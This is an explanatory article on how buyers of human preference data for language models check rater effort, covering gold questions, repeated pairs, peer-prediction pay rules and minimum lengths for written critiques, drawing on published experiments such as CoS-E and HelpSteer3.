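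For 45 people, the checks were two gold questions, which were response pairs that the reward model ranked with more than 99.99% confidence. The other 45 saw the same two pairs, but with a sentence added to the user's message that identified it as an attention check and specified which response to select. The researchers measured accuracy on the other seven pairs, which also had fairly clear answers.

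| Type of check | Accuracy of people who passed both | Accuracy of people who failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed items | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The larger gap is only weak evidence that gold questions are better at identifying accurate raters, because the two gaps differ by about four points, or less than a third of one comparison per person. If ten people in each group failed, for example, chance alone would typically move that difference by about seven points in either direction. It is still plausible that gold questions are better, because they require the same judgment as the rest of the work.

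Both instructed items also had design problems. One told raters to select a response that explained how to make an ex feel bad on social media, although their task was to choose the safer response. Because the instruction was part of the user's message, a careful rater might have treated it as something to judge. On the other item, the required response was also the safer one, so raters could miss the instruction and still pass. Both problems would tend to shrink the gap for instructed items.

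Liu and colleagues suggest that gold questions may also encourage people to be careful. The gap can't show this, because gold questions can sort accurate raters from inaccurate ones without changing how either group works. To test whether the questions made people more careful, the researchers would have to compare the average accuracy of everyone in each experimental group, ideally with a third group that had no checks, which the experiment lacked.

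### How easy a gold question should be

Very easy questions can detect raters who sometimes guess, but not those who skim every item. Suppose a careful rater gets a question right 99.99% of the time. In the two models described earlier, a half-effort rater gets it right about 75% of the time if they guess on half the items, but about 99% of the time if they are a bit less reliable on every item.

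The next table compares two tests of 20 questions each. In the first, a careful rater has a 99.99% chance of answering each question correctly and must get all 20 right to pass. In the second, the chance is 95% and the rater must get at least 18 right.

| Test | Careful raters who pass | Half-effort raters who sometimes guess | Half-effort raters who are less reliable throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
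| 20 near-certain questions | 99.8% | 0.3% | 82% |
| 20 slightly harder questions | 92% | 6% | 25% |

The harder test is much better at detecting partial effort, but one careful rater in 13 fails it. A buyer who drops raters or withholds bonuses for failing it will therefore treat some careful raters unfairly. The near-certain test is fairer but lets through most raters who skim. A reasonable compromise would be to use some questions of each kind and seek more evidence before dropping anyone who fails only the harder ones.

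The buyer can partly avoid this trade-off by choosing questions whose answers are certain once a rater has checked them but not obvious at a glance. The Everest question is a fair example, because its wrong answer is friendly and well organized but anyone can look up the boiling point. An error planted in the third paragraph of an otherwise good response would work similarly. A reward model's certainty is not enough to identify such questions, because it is also high for pairs in which one response is plainly terrible.

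### Showing a rater the same pair twice

Gold questions need a right answer, which many comparisons lack. In their companion paper, *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues propose self-consistency monitoring, in which the buyer shows a rater some of the same pairs twice and counts how often the two choices match. In their model, a rater handles a share θ of the pairs carefully and flips a coin on the others. The chance of a match is

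P(same choice twice) = 1/2 + θ(1 − δ)/2

where δ/2 is the chance that even a careful rater changes their mind. If δ is 0.1, a careful rater matches 95% of the time, a half-effort rater 72.5% and someone who always flips a coin 50%.

The usual alternative is to have an expert label some of the same pairs and count how often the rater agrees. This works badly on close calls. If a careful rater and the expert each have a 60% chance of preferring Response 1, they agree 52% of the time, compared with 50% if the rater flipped a coin. Liu and colleagues estimate that, for three of the four datasets they studied, an expert would have to check at least 100 to 500 pairs per rater to judge effort reasonably well. They point out that a buyer who could afford this for every rater could pay the experts to do the labeling instead.

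Repeating pairs avoids relying on the expert's opinion, but the formula probably overstates how well this works. It assumes that careful raters are equally stable on every pair, but a careful rater who finds two poems about equally good may pick one today and the other next week. Repeating pairs on which the rater expressed a strong preference would be safer. Someone who called Response 1 "much better" in the morning and Response 2 "much better" in the afternoon probably didn't read them carefully both times.

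The method's main weakness is that it misses raters who are consistently superficial. Someone who always picks the longer response will give matching answers 100% of the time, compared with 95% for the careful rater. If the buyer pays a bonus for consistency, following a simple rule becomes the easiest and surest way to earn it.

When a comparison is shown twice, swapping the positions of the two responses exposes raters who always pick the one on the left, because they will contradict themselves. It doesn't expose raters who prefer longer responses, because swapping doesn't change which response is longer. The buyer can catch those raters only with gold questions in which the longer response is wrong.

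### Warnings and feedback

Knowing about checks could make people more careful. Clifford and Jerit (2015), in *Do Attempts to Improve Respondent Attention Increase Social Desirability Bias?*, tried four warning messages in an online survey, and three significantly improved engagement. They also found some evidence that warnings led people to give more socially desirable answers. In a preference task, a similar effect might push raters towards the response that seems more respectable. Rettig and Blom add that people who have been warned may just look out for checks instead of reading everything more carefully.

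Pointing out a specific mistake may not help. In one experiment, Blatte and Schaffner took people who had supported both raising and cutting police spending, and asked a random group of them whether they had meant to. Just under half said no. A few pages later in the survey, 33% of those who had been asked contradicted themselves about abortion, compared with 35% of those who hadn't. Those who had been asked didn't slow down either, but they faced no penalty for carrying on as before.

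Hettiachchi and colleagues had more success with visible gold, which means gold questions that the buyer reveals after the worker has answered. In the face-drawing task described earlier, workers then saw the correct boxes next to their own, with a score and a count of missed faces. With one such question for every four ordinary images, the average score rose from 73.7 to 75.5. Putting all the gold questions at the start gave the same average, but quality then fell as workers did more images, whereas it stayed steady when the feedback continued.

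The researchers also compared two consequences for doing badly on these questions, losing a bonus and receiving a warning about access to future work. They found no significant difference between the two, so a buyer may be able to save money by using warnings instead of bonuses.

An improved version raised the score to 79.3. Gold questions appeared often at first and less often later, which reduced them from 20 to 11 per 100 images. Workers could see their running accuracy in a banner and earn bonuses for reaching higher tiers. Anyone who failed a gold question got another one next, and the system could block people who failed three in a row. Because these changes were made together, nobody can tell how much each contributed. Some of the gain may also have come from removing poor workers rather than improving anyone's work.

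The same approach should also work for comparisons with a factual answer. A rater who picked Response 2 on the Everest item would immediately see that the temperature was wrong, and might check the next one. Feedback on a choice between two decent poems would mostly teach raters the buyer's taste. That could be useful if the raters are meant to judge as the developer's staff would, but it would spoil the data if the buyer wants to know what the public likes.

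## Paying raters for agreement with one another

Gold questions and accuracy bonuses require items with known answers, and a choice between two decent poems has no known answer. The buyer can still compare a rater's answer with other raters' answers. In the simplest scheme, agreement pay, a rater earns a fixed sum, say 20 cents, when their answer matches that of another rater picked at random.

Paying raters for agreeing with one another can reward them for misreporting their own judgments. Suppose a rater earns 20 cents if her label matches that of another rater chosen at random. She finds a joke offensive but thinks only 30% of the other raters do. By her estimate, calling it offensive would earn her 6 cents on average (30% of 20 cents), while calling it harmless would earn her 14 cents (70% of 20 cents).

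When raters choose between two options, paying them for agreement gives them a reason to misreport their view only if they think they are outnumbered. A rater who expects most others to share their view does best by reporting it. So paying for agreement should distort answers most on questions where raters can guess the majority view and know they don't share it.

Economists and computer scientists have proposed several rules that pay for agreement without favoring popular answers. The general name for them is peer prediction.

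### Treating a report as a forecast

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed that the buyer use each rater's report to forecast what another rater, the peer, will report. The first rater is then paid according to how good the forecast was:

score = ln P(peer's report | rater's report)

The buyer works out the probabilities from past ratings. Suppose half of a model's responses are good and half are poor, and raters approve of 85% of the good ones and 45% of the poor ones, or 65% overall. If one rater approves of a response, it is more likely to be good, so the chance that a peer approves rises to 71%. If the first rater disapproves, that chance falls to 54%.

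| Rater's report | Score if the peer approves | Score if the peer disapproves |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | ln 0.71 = −0.34 | ln 0.29 = −1.24 |
| Disapprove | ln 0.54 = −0.62 | ln 0.46 = −0.78 |

A rater who dislikes a response knows that the peer will probably like it, so paying simply for agreement would reward a false approval. Under this scoring rule, an honest "disapprove" scores −0.69 on average and a false "approve" scores −0.75. The false report makes the forecast too confident, and the rater loses more when the peer disapproves than they gain when the peer approves. The buyer can make all the payments positive by adding a constant, without changing which report pays best.

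In this example, though, a rater who reads carefully and reports honestly scores only slightly higher than one who approves everything without reading, averaging −0.632 rather than −0.656. If careful reading takes 15p worth of the rater's time, each point has to be worth about £6.20 for the difference to cover it. The pay for a single judgment would then vary by as much as £5.60, depending on what the peer said. Miller and colleagues suggest averaging the score over several peers, which would reduce the variation but not remove it.

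The rule also assumes that the raters and the buyer agree on the probabilities, and that raters trust the buyer's calculations and expect their peers to be honest. If some raters are harsher than others or like different things, the buyer has to estimate separate probabilities for each type of rater.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, found a way to manage without knowing the probabilities. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts what share of raters will give each possible answer. Answers that turn out to be more common than predicted earn more:

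information score = ln(actual share / predicted share)

The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Each rater also receives an accuracy score, which is zero if their own predictions are perfect and negative otherwise.

Suppose 30% of raters call the joke offensive. Those raters had predicted that 40% would, and the others had predicted 20%. The geometric mean of the predictions is about 25%. "Offensive" then scores about 0.20 and "harmless" about −0.05, so the minority answer earns more.

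This encourages honesty only if the rater expects it in advance. Someone who finds the joke offensive tends to treat their own reaction as evidence about other people's, so they predict a higher share of "offensive" answers than someone who finds it harmless. They expect the others to underestimate that share, and so expect "offensive" to score better. Prelec concludes that honest answers have the highest expected score even for people who think they are in the minority.

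Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) point out in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* that this scheme's guarantee holds only as the number of raters per question grows without limit. HelpSteer3-Preference used three to five. With three raters, the actual share who chose a given answer can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. A version for small groups exists, but it lets everyone earn the maximum by giving the same answer. Predicting other people's answers also takes time that the buyer has to pay for.

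### Subtracting agreement expected by chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh's own rule needs only the raters' answers. It uses the fact that each rater judges many items:

reward = agreement on this item − agreement expected from answers to other items

If one rater labels a share f of their other items "safe" and the peer labels a share g of theirs "safe", the expected agreement is

fg + (1 − f)(1 − g)

The two sets of other items must not overlap. The table shows how this works for pairs of raters who behave the same way. Agreement is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and the figure for careful raters in the third row is invented.

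| What both raters do | Actual agreement | Expected agreement | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call everything safe | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Call 90% of items safe at random | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| Read carefully and call 90% safe | 92% | 82% | 0.10 |

The subtraction also makes some unpopular answers pay better than popular ones. A rater's answer to one item counts towards the expected agreement on their other items, so a common answer reduces their pay for those items more. Overall, the expected payment for an answer is the chance that the peer gives it on this item, minus the chance that the peer gives it on other items. Suppose raters call only 10% of all jokes offensive, but one rater expects 30% of the others to call this joke offensive. The rater's expected payment is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 for "offensive" and 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 for "harmless".

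Preference labels don't get this protection if the buyer shuffles the order of the responses, because each position then wins about half the time across the dataset. A rater who expects only 30% of peers to share their choice can expect to earn 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 for reporting it honestly and 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 for siding with the majority. Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof doesn't cover this rater, because they assume that every item has a right answer and that careful raters are more likely than not to find it.

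### What an equilibrium promises

All three papers show that truth-telling is an equilibrium. This means that if every other rater is honest, no rater can earn more on average by being dishonest. It doesn't mean that the others will be honest, or that honesty is the only equilibrium.

Other equilibria can even pay raters more than honesty does. Under the forecasting rule, each rater scores −0.34 if everyone approves of everything, compared with an average of −0.63 when everyone is honest. A rater who disapproved when the others approved would score −0.62, so nobody has a reason to switch.

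Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is the best-paid equilibrium under their payment rule. But in their model, a rater who makes no effort can only guess or repeat the same answer. Real raters can also use shortcuts that give different answers for different items, such as always picking the longer response.

If two raters take this shortcut, they always agree. Their expected agreement with shuffled positions is 50%, so they earn 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50 per item. Careful raters who agree about 73% of the time, as InstructGPT's contractors did, earn 0.73 − 0.50 = 0.23, which is less than half as much for much more work.

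If careful raters choose the longer response 60% of the time, a lone rater who takes the shortcut of always choosing it earns 0.10 instead of 0.23. But the shortcut pays better as more raters use it. On these figures, it pays more than careful rating once about a quarter of raters use it, even before counting the time it saves.

*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar result for students who grade each other's work. Alice Gao and colleagues found in 2016 that everyone using a low-effort shortcut was an equilibrium, and that no other outcome would have made any grader better off without making another worse off.

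Dasgupta and Ghosh show that in their model, careful work is essentially the only equilibrium if each item has even a small chance of going to a trusted, honest rater. If raters could use a length shortcut, a few trusted raters wouldn't be enough. In the example above, careful raters would have to make up more than three quarters of the pool.

Raters might also learn over time which behavior pays. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) proves that under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, certain kinds of learning algorithms all end up reporting honestly on two-option questions. Because the proof is about algorithms, it is only indirect evidence about people.

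### A rule designed for comparisons

In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) point out that the earlier multi-item rules assume the items are interchangeable. Comparisons aren't, because a person who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C. The rule they propose uses this tendency.

The scheme needs three responses to the same prompt and three raters. The first rater compares A with B, the second compares C with B, and the third compares C with A. Suppose the first rater prefers A to B. Then A is probably strong and B is probably weak, so C is likely to beat B and lose to A. The first rater therefore gets a bonus if the second rater prefers C to B, and a penalty if the third prefers C to A.

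Chen and colleagues tested the rule on existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people. More than 75% of the people would have earned a positive payment with their real rankings, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. The rule can therefore distinguish real preferences from random ones, but nobody was paid, so the test doesn't show how people would behave under it.

The 249 people were also unusually alike. All were women aged 30 to 49 who had spent more than five minutes on the ranking, and most had grown up in the same part of Japan. The researchers chose them to fit the model's assumptions, but report that the rule still held when they loosened the selection criteria.

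They think the assumption of similar tastes is reasonable for judging the quality of a language model's output but may fail for political opinions. Even when raters judge quality, the rule can reward shortcuts. Raters who all rank responses by length never contradict each other, so they would earn more than careful raters who sometimes disagree.

### Scoring written critiques

The rules so far work for labels, but two raters hardly ever write the same critique. Lu and colleagues get around this by asking a language model how well one review predicts another. Their first version gives a reviewer the score

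ln P(peer's review | this review)

where P is the probability that the language model assigns to the peer's text after reading the first review. A review that identifies a flaw in the experiments makes a peer's complaint about the same flaw less surprising, so it scores well.

A vague review can also score fairly well by repeating the paper's topic. The second version therefore gives the language model the paper's abstract as well:

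ln P(peer's review | this review, abstract)

Reviewers no longer earn credit for anything the language model could predict from the abstract. Before scoring, another language model rewrites both reviews in a standard form, so that reviewers don't gain from writing in a similar style.

The tests used 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2020, and about 198,000 Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants. The researchers damaged reviews by swapping in a review of something else, deleting every other sentence, or deleting every other judgment. Average scores under the first version fell in every test, though less clearly for some of the Yelp reviews.

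They then replaced human reviews of ICLR papers with reviews written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which they treated as lower in quality. The last column is an estimate based on the average and spread of the changes, whose distribution was roughly bell-shaped. Scores from the two versions are on different scales.

| Replacement | Scoring version | Average fall in score | Standard deviation | Replacement scores higher |
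|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Without abstract | 10.0 | 19.3 | 30% of the time |
| GPT-4 | Without abstract | 2.9 | 20.5 | 44% of the time |
| GPT-3.5 | With abstract | 9.2 | 14.2 | 26% of the time |
| GPT-4 | With abstract | 5.4 | 14.7 | 36% of the time |

Adding the abstract clearly helps, but GPT-4 would still beat the human reviewer more than a third of the time. This is far too unreliable to set the pay for one critique. It might work for an average over 100 critiques, because a 5.4-point gap would then be several times larger than the random error.

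Lu and colleagues scored existing or machine-written text and paid nobody. A paid rater would look for ways to raise their score, and the researchers say they have not studied more sophisticated manipulation. The models they used are also several generations old. Newer models should be better at predicting reviews, but also at writing reviews that score well.

For critiques of AI responses, a buyer could replace the abstract with a generic critique written by a chatbot. Raters would then earn little for remarks like "clear but could be more concise". They would also earn little for spotting an error that the peer missed, because mentioning the error doesn't help predict what the peer wrote. A buyer who wants unusual insights would have to pay for them separately.

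*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses a similar method to evaluate and train language models. It scores a model's answer by how much the answer helps an "expert" model predict another model's answer. This avoids having to pay people, but it can't show how people would respond to the same incentives.

### Experiments with paid people

In 2014, Gao and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers play a simple peer prediction game repeatedly. They explained the general mechanism and showed the possible earnings, but left out the mathematics. According to the review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), the workers quickly coordinated on untruthful reports that paid better, and they were less honest than workers who had no incentive to be truthful.

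The game probably made coordination easier than in real rating work, because players could see the payoffs and adjust over many rounds. But raters who work on the same project for weeks also have time to learn, and some share a chat room.

Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, had better results. They tested social and financial incentives on online workers analyzing content. Workers were more accurate when the researchers offered them financial incentives and also asked them to think about their peers' responses. The two schemes that worked were Prelec's truth serum and a penalty for disagreeing with other workers. The others generally had weak effects.

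The crude rule of punishing disagreement worked in a task that could be scored for accuracy. In this task, a careful worker would usually expect other careful workers to reach the same answer, so punishing disagreement works much like punishing mistakes. The result is good evidence for using agreement pay on fact-checking, but much weaker evidence for using it on poems.

In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017), thousands of Mechanical Turk workers tossed a coin five times and earned an extra cent for each head they reported. Honest workers would report about 50% tails, but the control group reported 43%. Another group heard that an algorithm developed by MIT researchers would measure how truthful they were, and that the top third would get a 50-cent bonus. They reported 47% tails.

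The truth serum removed more than half of the apparent dishonesty, but probably not for the reason Prelec gives. The result of a fair coin toss tells a worker almost nothing about other people's tosses, so the formula gives them little reason to report it honestly. The workers also didn't know the formula, which is why Frank and colleagues call this the "intimidation" version. In a similar experiment with dice, showing workers the score for each option didn't significantly improve on the warning alone.

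Another problem with a bonus for the top third is that it may reward dishonesty. Peer prediction rules generally make honesty the best way to get a high average score, but a rater who wants to finish in the top third may do better with a riskier strategy whose scores are lower on average but vary more. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a stricter standard, under which honesty gives a rater at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy.

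They found that no existing peer prediction rule naturally meets this standard without strong assumptions, and they designed one that does for questions with two possible answers. Until buyers have tried such rules on paid raters, it seems safer to pay raters in proportion to their scores than to set a pass mark or hold a contest.

A rule that encourages honesty may still measure a rater's work poorly. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) argues that a rule's equilibrium properties are not enough to show whether it suits a particular use. For instance, if a buyer also uses the scores to decide whom to rehire, it matters how closely those scores track the quality of each rater's work.

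### Whether agreement pay suppresses minority views

The most serious objection to agreement pay is that it encourages people to report what they expect others to say. If the 30% of raters who found the joke offensive all gave the majority's answer to get paid, the buyer would see 100% agreement and might even take that as proof of good data.

This matters most for value-laden questions, such as whether a joke is offensive or a request is too harmful to answer. People often know what the majority thinks about these, and a buyer who wants to represent the public needs to hear from those who disagree. It matters less for factual questions, where people who disagree with most careful raters are often wrong. A filter that drops outlying judgments, like the one in HelpSteer3, could create similar pressure to agree if raters thought it affected their pay.

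Prelec's scheme addresses part of the objection. If everyone correctly predicts that 30% of raters will find the joke offensive, both answers have an information score of zero, so the minority loses nothing by being honest. But the scheme can penalize a minority whose size raters overestimate. If raters predict 40% and the true figure is 30%, "offensive" scores −0.29. A rater who finds the joke offensive and expects this penalty has a reason to call it harmless.

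Another reply is to compare raters only with people like them. Suppose a fifth of the raters belong to a group in which 70% find the joke offensive, compared with 20% of everyone else. Overall, 30% of raters find it offensive. If the buyer compares members of the group only with each other, those who find the joke offensive match their peers 70% of the time and have no reason to hide their opinion.

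Chen and colleagues took a related approach with data from the music site Last.fm. Under their rule, users receive a bonus for agreeing with a friend and a penalty for agreeing with someone who isn't a friend. When the researchers applied it to whether users listened to Lady Gaga, more than 76% would have earned a positive payment by answering honestly, compared with half if everyone had answered at random.

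But comparing raters with similar people shifts the pressure to conform onto the minority within each group. The 30% of the group who think the joke is harmless agree with most raters overall, but they are now compared with peers who mostly disagree with them. The buyer also has to know which groups matter for each question, and people can belong to several.

For value-laden items, a buyer can avoid these problems by not paying for agreement and relying on gold questions elsewhere in the batch. A buyer who wants to use agreement pay could first offer it to a random half of the raters and pay the rest a flat fee. If 30% of the flat-fee group call the joke offensive but only 15% of the group paid for agreement do, the payment is probably changing what raters report.

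## Minimum and maximum lengths for written critiques

Many buyers set length rules because a computer can count the words in a critique very cheaply, while judging whether they are useful takes a person's time. The two invented critiques below are of Response 2, the friendly four-paragraph answer that gives 100 °C as the boiling point of water on top of Everest.

- "It gives the sea-level boiling point. On Everest, water boils at about 70 °C."
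- "The response is partially helpful. It is well organized and friendly, and it addresses the user's question in a clear way. However, there are some issues with the accuracy of the information. Overall, the response would benefit from more careful attention to detail and from a closer focus on the facts."

If the buyer requires at least 50 words, the 14-word critique fails and the 51-word critique passes, although only the short one identifies the mistake.

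### Kinds of length rule

Length rules take at least six forms, and buyers often combine them.

- A hard minimum stops the rater from submitting anything shorter than a set number of words, characters or sentences.
- A hard maximum does the same for anything longer.
- A target range appears in the instructions, for example 2 to 10 sentences, and the buyer may or may not enforce it.
- A fixed opening phrase makes every critique start the same way, usually with an overall verdict.
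- The size of the answer box hints at how much the buyer expects.
- Encouragement asks for detail without setting a number, for instance by telling raters that their comments matter.

A minimum length works somewhat better when it is set in words rather than sentences. Raters can satisfy a two-sentence minimum with "It is bad. It is wrong." A word minimum rules that out, though raters can still reach it easily with filler like "attention to detail".

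### Measuring information

Padding is text that meets a length rule without adding information, so a buyer needs some way to measure information to detect it. One option is to count the distinct points in a critique. In *Open-Ended Questions in Web Surveys* (2009), Smyth, Dillman and colleagues counted the themes in survey answers, meaning separate ideas that answered the question, and noted whether the person elaborated on any of them. Two coders agreed about the themes in 79% of answers, so even counting points takes some judgment. False points also add as much to the count as true ones.

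A buyer can also measure accuracy by planting errors in a response and counting how many the rater finds and how many the rater makes up. This works only for the kinds of error the buyer thought to plant. When critiques are meant to improve responses, the buyer can instead check whether an editor could act on them. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues had editors summarize their changes, then used a language model to judge which critiques those changes addressed.

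Length is some indication of quality when writers have no length target. Scheurer and colleagues had a model rewrite each summary five times and tried several ways of choosing the best version. People preferred the longest rewrite to a random one 65% of the time. The method the researchers adopted, asking a language model which rewrite had used the critique best, won only 56% of the time. But these were summaries, not critiques, and the model was not rewarded for making them longer, whereas raters who must write at least 50 words benefit from adding filler.

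Schmidt, Gummer and Roßmann (2020), in *Effects of Respondent and Survey Characteristics on the Response Quality*, suggest that longer answers are more accurate only up to a point. Beyond that, extra length can mean that the person hasn't bothered to sort out their thoughts. They studied a question about the most important problem facing the country, which someone could answer well with just "unemployment". They argue that whether anyone can interpret an answer is a better test of its quality than length.

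A newer approach is to measure the language of the response. In *Measuring the Response Quality of Open-Ended Questions in a Demographic Web Survey*, Xu, van den Bosch and colleagues (2026) asked 464 Dutch women about their uncertainty over having children. They analyzed features of the answers such as how common the words were and how many content words each clause contained. Different wordings of the question changed some of these features in ways that length and response time did not reveal. Xu and colleagues also note that researchers usually assume satisficing leads to shorter answers, but nobody has shown that it does. Their measures may help a buyer compare two sets of instructions, but they would be a poor basis for pay because a rater could raise the score by writing convoluted sentences with no substance.

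### Bigger boxes and polite requests

The best experimental evidence on length comes from methods less strict than a required minimum. According to Smyth and colleagues, an early clue came from a printing error that gave some interviewers larger spaces for recording answers. Those interviewers wrote down longer answers.

Smyth and colleagues ran three web surveys of students at Washington State University, each with 1,054 to 1,528 respondents. They randomly varied the size of the answer box and the text around it. In some versions, students read a note that the box did not limit the length of their answer. In others, they first read that the question was "very important", that they should take their time, or both.

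Doubling the size of the box had no significant effect on the length or content of answers from students who responded early. Late responders, who were probably less motivated, wrote three to seven more words when given the larger box. The table shows some of the results for late responders, with the figure for the plainer version first.

| Change | Average words | Average themes | Students who elaborated |
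|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large | 28.8 to 35.4 | 2.6 to 3.1 | 53.6% to 58.9% |
| Note about length, small box | 26.1 to 44.9 | 2.0 to 2.4 | 48.2% to 74.5% |
| Note about length, large box | 32.6 to 42.1 | 2.3 to 2.2 | 61.5% to 65.9% |
| "Very important" | 23.0 to 37.4 | 2.2 to 2.8 | 38.0% to 56.7% |
| "Take your time" | 23.0 to 31.2 | 2.2 to 2.3 | 38.0% to 61.4% |

Every change made answers significantly longer, but two of them added hardly any themes. The others increased length proportionally more than the number of themes. With the small box, students who didn't see the note wrote about 13 words per theme. Those who saw it wrote 19 more words on average, but added only about one theme for every 47 extra words.

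Much of the rest was elaboration, which is often useful in a critique. "The temperature is wrong" and "the temperature is wrong because it ignores the low air pressure on Everest" make the same point, but the longer version would help an editor more. A buyer who counts only distinct points would miss that difference.

Asking people to write more can also lead some to skip the question. When Smyth and colleagues used both introductory sentences in their second survey, the share of students who skipped the question rose by four to six percentage points. In the third survey, the same combination reduced skipping among early responders by about six points, so the risk is uncertain.

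These students received two dollars and took the survey once. A paid rater writing a fortieth critique may no longer be motivated by a sentence about how much their comments matter. The experiments also didn't include a hard minimum, so they don't show how people behave when the form won't let them continue until they've written enough.

The position of an open question may matter as much as its wording. Across 29 German web surveys, Schmidt and colleagues found fewer interpretable answers when the open question came later in the questionnaire. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, though they did not assign the positions at random. A buyer who wants critiques and ratings in one session might get better critiques by asking for them before the ratings.

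### "Rivers flow trough valleys."

A hard minimum length failed badly in CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations), a dataset that Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected on Mechanical Turk for *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*. Workers saw a multiple-choice question with its correct answer, highlighted the relevant words in the question, and then wrote a short explanation of why the answer was right.

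The software blocked anyone who highlighted nothing, wrote fewer than four words, or merely copied from the question or the answer choices. The researchers later deleted explanations that followed an obvious template, such as "[answer] is the only option that is correct", and collected new ones.

Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, found the sentence "Rivers flow trough valleys." in 119 of the 1,221 explanations in the development set, or nearly one in ten. It seemed to be a valid explanation in only one case, and they suspect that someone used it as a default placeholder. The sentence has exactly four words, copies nothing and isn't a template about the answer.

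In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) found the sentence 529 times in the full dataset and think a single worker was probably responsible. They also counted 522 variants of "this word is the most relevant" and 134 uses of "health complications". It's unclear how the latter, with only two words, passed the four-word check. The three placeholders make up 1,185 of the 10,962 explanations, or 11%.

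Many of the other explanations were bad in more varied ways. *WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) reports that when people judged 100 CoS-E explanations, a majority of raters called only 16 of them good. For a question about what you fill with ink to print, the answer was "printer" and the explanation was "health complications". Another worker's explanation for finding a cheap book in a discount store was "discount shop retail shop", which is also exactly four words. Sun and colleagues classified the whole development set and found that 88% of explanations added no background knowledge.

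The minimum length was not the only cause of this problem, but it may have hidden the problem without making anyone more careful. A worker who pastes the same sentence hundreds of times would presumably have typed a single letter if the form had allowed it. A single letter is easy to spot, but a grammatical sentence about rivers looks like a valid response until someone reads the question.

Some of the questions also left workers with little to explain, such as why you fill a printer with ink. A rater who has to criticize a perfectly good response likewise has little to say.

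Simpler precautions would have helped more than a higher minimum. Rajani and colleagues collected only one explanation per question, so they couldn't compare workers. Capping the number of explanations per worker would have limited the damage. Software that counted repeated answers could have flagged the rivers sentence within minutes, although raters can now get around this check by asking a chatbot for variations.

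### Similar minimums, very different results

CoS-E's minimum was typical. Wiegreffe and Marasović compare it with two other large explanation datasets, e-SNLI and VCR. In e-SNLI, workers explained why one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *From Recognition to Cognition* (Rowan Zellers and colleagues, 2018) describes VCR, in which workers wrote questions about film scenes, answered them and gave a reason for each answer.

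| Dataset | Minimum for an explanation | Other controls | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 3 words | Explanations had to make sense on their own and cover the less obvious points. The researchers replaced template-like ones, 11% of the total. | Raters called 78 of 100 good |
| CoS-E | 4 words | Workers highlighted a word, and software blocked copied text. The researchers replaced some templates. | Raters called 16 of 100 good |
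| VCR | 5 words | Workers passed an exam and referred to objects in the image. Reviewers checked samples and gave feedback. | Nearly every explanation was unique, and people picked the right one out of four 93% of the time |

The tasks differ too much for a fair comparison, and the VCR figures measure something else. Still, e-SNLI got far better explanations than CoS-E with a lower minimum length, so a word or two in the minimum can't account for the difference. The researchers' instructions and checks seem to matter much more.

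Early in the project, VCR's workers sometimes wrote detailed stories that had little to do with the image, which is the opposite of the problem in CoS-E. Nothing suggests that the five-word minimum caused this, since the stories were much longer than that, and no minimum could have prevented it, because an imaginative worker can invent a story of any length.

Zellers and colleagues responded by making workers mark each answer as likely (more than a 75% chance of being right), possible or unlikely. The researchers never used these ratings for the VCR task, but found that asking for them discouraged workers from repeatedly inventing far-fetched answers. A buyer of critiques could similarly ask raters how sure they are that each fault is real.

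The project paid 22 cents for each set of question, answer and reason, which workers said came to between $8 and $25 an hour. It also paid its best workers 40 cents a time to write detailed feedback on about one in 50 of other people's submissions. This added less than a cent, on average, to the cost of each submission.

### HelpSteer3's 50 to 250 words

For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues asked for much longer critiques. They recruited more than 7,000 people in over 80 countries and asked them to write 2 to 10 sentences, or 50 to 250 words, about how helpful each response was. Every critique had to begin by calling the response "not", "slightly", "partially", "mostly" or "perfectly" helpful. Three to five people critiqued each response.

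The critiques averaged 438 characters, or roughly 73 words. That is closer to the minimum than to the 250-word maximum, which can rarely have limited what people wrote. The table shows how the averages varied between tasks. The figures on editing come from a smaller set of 14,461 responses.

| Task | Average critique | Critiques kept per edit, out of three | Change in response length after editing |
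|---|---|---|---|
| General | 438 characters (73 words) | 2.4 | +34 characters |
| Science | 446 characters (74 words) | 2.3 | −28 characters |
| Coding | 519 characters (86 words) | 2.5 | +782 characters |
| Languages other than English | 339 characters (57 words) | 2.0 | −91 characters |

Wang and colleagues kept a critique in the editing data only if it suggested an improvement and the editor's summary addressed it. Critiques of coding responses were the longest and the most likely to be kept, while critiques of non-English responses were the shortest and the least likely to be kept.

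This doesn't mean longer critiques are better. The researchers think code gave people more concrete faults to point out, whereas the prompts in other languages were simpler and needed less fact-checking. If so, both length and usefulness depended on how much was wrong with the response. The difference may also have arisen because people wrote every critique in English, even when the response was in another language.

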